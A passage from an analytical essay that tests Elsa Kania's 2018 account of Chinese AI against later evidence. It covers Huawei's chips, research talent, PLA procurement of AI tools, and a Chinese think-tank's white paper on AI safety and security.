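The main domestic alternative comes from Huawei. Kania had cited "a flurry of start-ups" as a sign that Chinese investment in AI chips was paying off, but Huawei is a large telecoms company, like ZTE. It makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. China has plenty of electricity, so power is not the obstacle. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity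 of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That figure compares two sites, so it does not measure China's total computing power against America's.

However, Huawei's chips are good enough for serious use. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026) reports DeepSeek's statement that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. Handling live traffic means running a finished model for users. It does not show that DeepSeek could train its best models without American chips, and training is where Ding thought China depended most on foreign GPUs.

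The weakness in chips remains, though it is less severe. In 2018 China had few AI chips of its own to fall back on, and it now has usable ones but not enough. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leading American models despite the shortage, but it limits how many customers they can serve. Moonshot, for example, had to turn away new subscribers.

### Research and talent since 2018

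Chinese models are only a few months behind the best, but this doesn't show that the research gap has closed or that China now produces the "major original results" that the symposium wanted. A country that is very good at following others' research would also have such models. Ding observed in 2018 that Chinese researchers could already replicate the most advanced algorithms quickly, wherever they were developed, but he and Wang Haifeng thought China lacked fundamental innovation. Xi evidently thought there was more to do, since in April 2025 he was still asking for breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools.

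On talent, LeidenAsiaCentre's *The Future of Digital China* quotes Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, as saying in Beijing in July 2025 that "China has 50% of the world's AI researchers". By Tan's LinkedIn figures, China had less than 3 per cent of the world's AI professionals in 2017. No country could train people that fast, so most of the difference must come from who is counted. Huang was also courting Chinese business partners at the time and had good reason to flatter them. His figure is a sign that earlier accounts of a talent shortage are out of date, but it is not a reliable measurement, and it doesn't show how many of the very best researchers work in China.

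There are signs that China has become better at attracting and keeping skilled people. ETO's selection for April 2025 also includes an item on "Beijing's flood of returnees". In 2018 Kania described a government looking for incentives to recruit top experts from around the world. The reported restrictions on DeepSeek's staff suggest that by 2025 the government was at least as worried about losing researchers as about finding them.

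## What did she report about military AI and its dangers?

Chinese strategists divide their military's modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation brings in modern machinery, informatisation links it through networks and data, and intelligentisation adds AI. Intelligentised warfare is the kind the PLA expects to fight in the last stage, when AI is central to fighting power. AI would combine reports from satellites, radar and drones, suggest targets, and help commanders decide faster than an enemy could. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, notes that the PLA has issued no official guidance on how such a war would work and deliberately keeps its definitions vague.

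In the collection by Godement and colleagues, Kania reports that China's defence industry was already organising for this kind of war, and she links the PLA's interest in AI to concern about what other armed forces were doing. In October 2017 a Chinese general, Liu Guozhi, called intelligentisation a rare opportunity to "overtake on the curve", a racing slogan that civilian officials also applied to the AI industry.

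Military-civil fusion is the policy of sharing technology, data and people between civilian and military organisations. Kania uses the term interchangeably with "civil-military integration", but *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) distinguishes between the two. Under Deng Xiaoping's civil-military integration, which began in 1978, state-owned arms makers produced civilian goods to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi later made it a national strategy. It aims to open defence contracts to civilian companies and give the PLA access to technology from the whole economy. Officials now use the term less often in public, but their goals for the defence sector have not changed.

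### The obstacles in aerospace

Kania names two people from the defence industry and cites the April 2018 symposium for both. Speakers there had reasons to stress what they lacked. Wu Ximing, of the state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China, pointed out that engineers often cannot apply commercial AI directly to military equipment. Liu Qiang, an aerospace researcher, complained of gaps in theory, technology and talent.

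A third obstacle was that companies, military units and universities each held part of the key data, which made it hard to share and to use in aerospace. Kania gives no source for this, but it directly follows the remark she attributes to Liu, so it may also come from the symposium.

Large defence companies were meanwhile drafting and promoting a plan for AI in aviation and aerospace over the next 15 years. It was an industry proposal, much like Li Yanhong's "China Brain", and was separate from the New Generation AI Development Plan. Kania does not name the companies, cite a document, or mention any targets or budget, so readers cannot tell from her chapter whether the plan led to anything.

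### What Chinese defence experts wrote later

Bresnick offers broader evidence on these complaints. He read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and closely studied the 59 that discussed barriers to developing or using it. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of those, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. One article, by authors at Tsinghua University, described Chinese military AI as still in its infancy, which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement.

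The articles also help explain Wu's point, for which Kania gives no reasons. Military systems produce much less data than civilian ones, so there is less to train an AI model on. An enemy may also jam communications, camouflage its equipment or corrupt the training data. A program that recognises objects well in ordinary photographs may therefore fail in battle.

The experts were more pessimistic about data than Kania was. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy reported that some military data was still on paper and that staff seldom digitised it. Others wrote that the branches of the PLA had difficulty sharing their data. Better organisation could solve these problems, but it could not make up for a lack of combat data. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and its exercises are less intense than real fighting.

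Chen (2026) reports in *US advisory body says China's data dominance gives it AI advantage* that a body advising the US Congress believes China could gain an edge by commercialising data as a strategic national asset. But data that companies can trade will not help train a missile's AI on how an enemy ship behaves under attack.

The experts also raised two problems that Kania does not mention. The PLA lacked common technical standards, so its systems might not work together, and it had no reliable way to test AI weapons in every situation they might meet.

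### What the PLA has been buying

Procurement records show more directly whether commercial AI is reaching the armed forces. McFaul and colleagues examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties still held 11 of the top 15 places among contract winners. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of these companies had started after 2010. In 2018, Kania wrote of a "limited but growing number" of technology companies working with the PLA. That number has clearly grown, although some of these companies may have undisclosed links to the state. McFaul and colleagues do not claim that military-civil fusion caused the change.

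Language models seem to have entered military use especially quickly. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that private companies won most of the PLA's contracts for tools built on DeepSeek's models. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on Chinese AI, announced in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). A ChinaTechNews summary, *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), describes procurement records in which the PLA sought servers to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system, and mentions medical records and software development among the uses that interested the PLA. The committees were arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, but the procurement records are stronger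 evidence than the committees' interpretation of them.

Baptista (2026) reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers had used models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence.

These cases weaken Wu's objection without refuting it. A model that summarises documents or writes code does much the same job in an army office as in a company. Aircraft and missiles, which were Wu's field, need far more adaptation.

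In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 requests for AI-related goods and services that the PLA published in the same two years. They focused on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. In one request, the PLA asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In others, it asked for deepfakes, tools for tracking American ships and submarines, and software to help officers make decisions. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA particularly wants decision-making software because it distrusts its own officers' judgment.

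Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments more than large weapons programmes. The requests show what the PLA wanted, but not whether it received anything that worked.

### The Pentagon's assessment

The US Department of Defense's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, gives a more modest picture of the equipment itself. Chinese companies advertised many AI-enabled weapons at the 2024 Zhuhai air show, but the department judged that their AI features were either aspirational or modest functions for narrow tasks. Several drones under development supposedly used AI to navigate and coordinate, but they generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions. The Pentagon has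 little reason to play down a rival's weapons, so its judgment is more credible, though a trade show would not reveal secret systems.

The Department of Defense also reported that the PLA was still working out its theory and doctrine for intelligentised warfare, that is, how to fight with AI. Liu had found a different kind of theory lacking, the science behind aerospace AI.

Liu's concern about researchers also persists. In CSET's *How AI Is Changing Warfare*, Bresnick says it is unclear whether the PLA has the technical talent to build world-class systems. China has a large civilian AI workforce, but the armed forces have to compete for it with employers who often pay better.

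Chips are another constraint, though Kania discusses them only in connection with the civilian economy. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA was asking for advanced chips designed by Nvidia and AMD and for models trained on American hardware.

### One word for safety and security

Kania's main source on the dangers of AI is a white paper that CAICT, a government think-tank, published in September 2018. The Chinese title uses *anquan*, which means both safety (avoiding accidents) and security (protection against enemies). Kania translates it as "safety and security" in her text and as "security" in her footnotes. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) mostly uses "security".

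The choice between "AI safety" and "AI security" may affect whether an English reader expects a paper about unreliable machines or one about hackers and armies. CAICT's researchers meant both senses, and also included using AI to protect networks and public order.

Kania quotes CAICT's description of AI as a "double-edged sword" and its warning that AI could be used to build a new kind of military strike force. She also quotes its prediction that intelligent weapons would make war more remote and precise. The excerpts from DigiChina show how much more CAICT covered:

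- **Technical flaws:** CAICT warned about algorithms that no one can explain, biased or corrupted training data, and systems that adapt poorly to uncertain conditions. Kania touches on technical failures in a later paragraph but gives no examples.
- **Jobs:** It expected AI to cause structural unemployment. It advised universities and vocational schools to cut, or even abolish, places in subjects that train people for work AI could do.
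- **Political control:** It recommended AI for censoring online content and monitoring public opinion. After accidents involving AI, it wanted officials to guide public opinion and reduce "social anxiety".
- **International restraint:** It urged countries to avoid an AI arms race and proposed a dialogue between governments.
- **Weak foundations:** It called China's AI industry "heavy on applications, light on foundations" and asked for work on sensors, chips and basic algorithms.

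In its paper, CAICT counted threats to China's political system among the dangers of AI, and it saw AI as a means of containing those threats. The paper's passages on political control most change the impression given by Kania's quotations, which alone might suggest that CAICT shared the worries of a European institute. Kania mentions social control elsewhere in her chapter but does not connect it with CAICT's paper.

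CAICT's remark about weak foundations supports her account of China's civilian weaknesses, and it comes from outside the symposium. But CAICT was also recommending more investment, so it had an interest in pointing out weaknesses.

### Whose fears were these?

Kania writes that "there are reasons for concern about a new arms race" as armed forces around the world pursue AI. This is her own judgment and has no footnote. She could have cited CAICT's call to avoid such a race as a Chinese source for this concern.

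She says that Chinese defence academics had also highlighted the risks of AI in warfare, and names Zhu Qichao of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. She does not say what he warned about, and her footnote gives only the title of a 2017 news article, which she translates as "AI Intervenes in Military Affairs or Assaults Humanity's Ethical Bottom Line". The "or" mistranslates a Chinese word that here means "may". The title means that AI's entry into military affairs may strike at humanity's moral bottom line, so Zhu's concern was at least partly ethical.

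This material does not establish Kania's claim that "Chinese leaders also recognise the risks", because a government can ignore a think-tank's advice and a professor at a military university does not speak for the high command. Xi's speech to the Politburo six days after her essay appeared is better evidence, because he told officials to study and prevent AI's potential risks and to keep it controllable. In April 2025 he again called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable.

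The journal articles do show that Zhu was not alone. Bresnick found that most of the experts he cites feared that AI and related technologies could encourage pre-emptive strikes, fuel arms races and make wars harder to contain. Many also doubted that existing systems were reliable enough for combat. This contradicts some American accounts of Chinese attitudes, and Bresnick cites the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as an example. He thinks the Chinese experts were unlikely to mislead deliberately, since they were writing for other Chinese specialists. But he warns that they may not have known about secret projects, and that censorship may have removed some views.

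Despite their fears, they still appeared to want China to develop AI weapons, as its best chance of defeating an opponent. This reasoning can sustain an arms race, since each side knows the danger but is more afraid of falling behind.

### Safety policy since 2018

China has since adopted several measures that CAICT recommended. CAICT recommended a personal information law that drew on the EU's data protection rules, and China passed one in 2021. CAICT also recommended standards and safety assessments for AI products. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, companies must pass a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. A standards committee set out detailed tests in 2024, and the first risk category on its list is content that violates "core socialist values".

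Other measures address dangers that Western researchers would also call safety problems. The same committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers the risk that people lose control of AI, but it is non-binding guidance. In February 2025, Chinese institutions including CAICT launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks.

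Analysts differ on how much Chinese concern about safety influences decisions. The cycle of control that Singer and Sheehan describe implies that leaders may loosen safety rules when they fear falling behind. Bresnick's findings suggest a more lasting motive for caution, at least in the armed forces, because officers have practical reasons to avoid weapons they cannot trust. Both views can be right, because a government can loosen rules for companies while its engineers keep working on reliability.

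Little of this policy applies to the PLA. The 2023 rules cover services offered to the public, not systems an organisation builds for its own use. The clearest public commitment on military AI came in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was a political statement with no means of verification, and it did not cover conventional weapons or the decision-making software the PLA has been requesting. Probasco and colleagues think a binding agreement is unlikely, but they recommend talks on that software because commanders who rely on it too heavily could misread a crisis.
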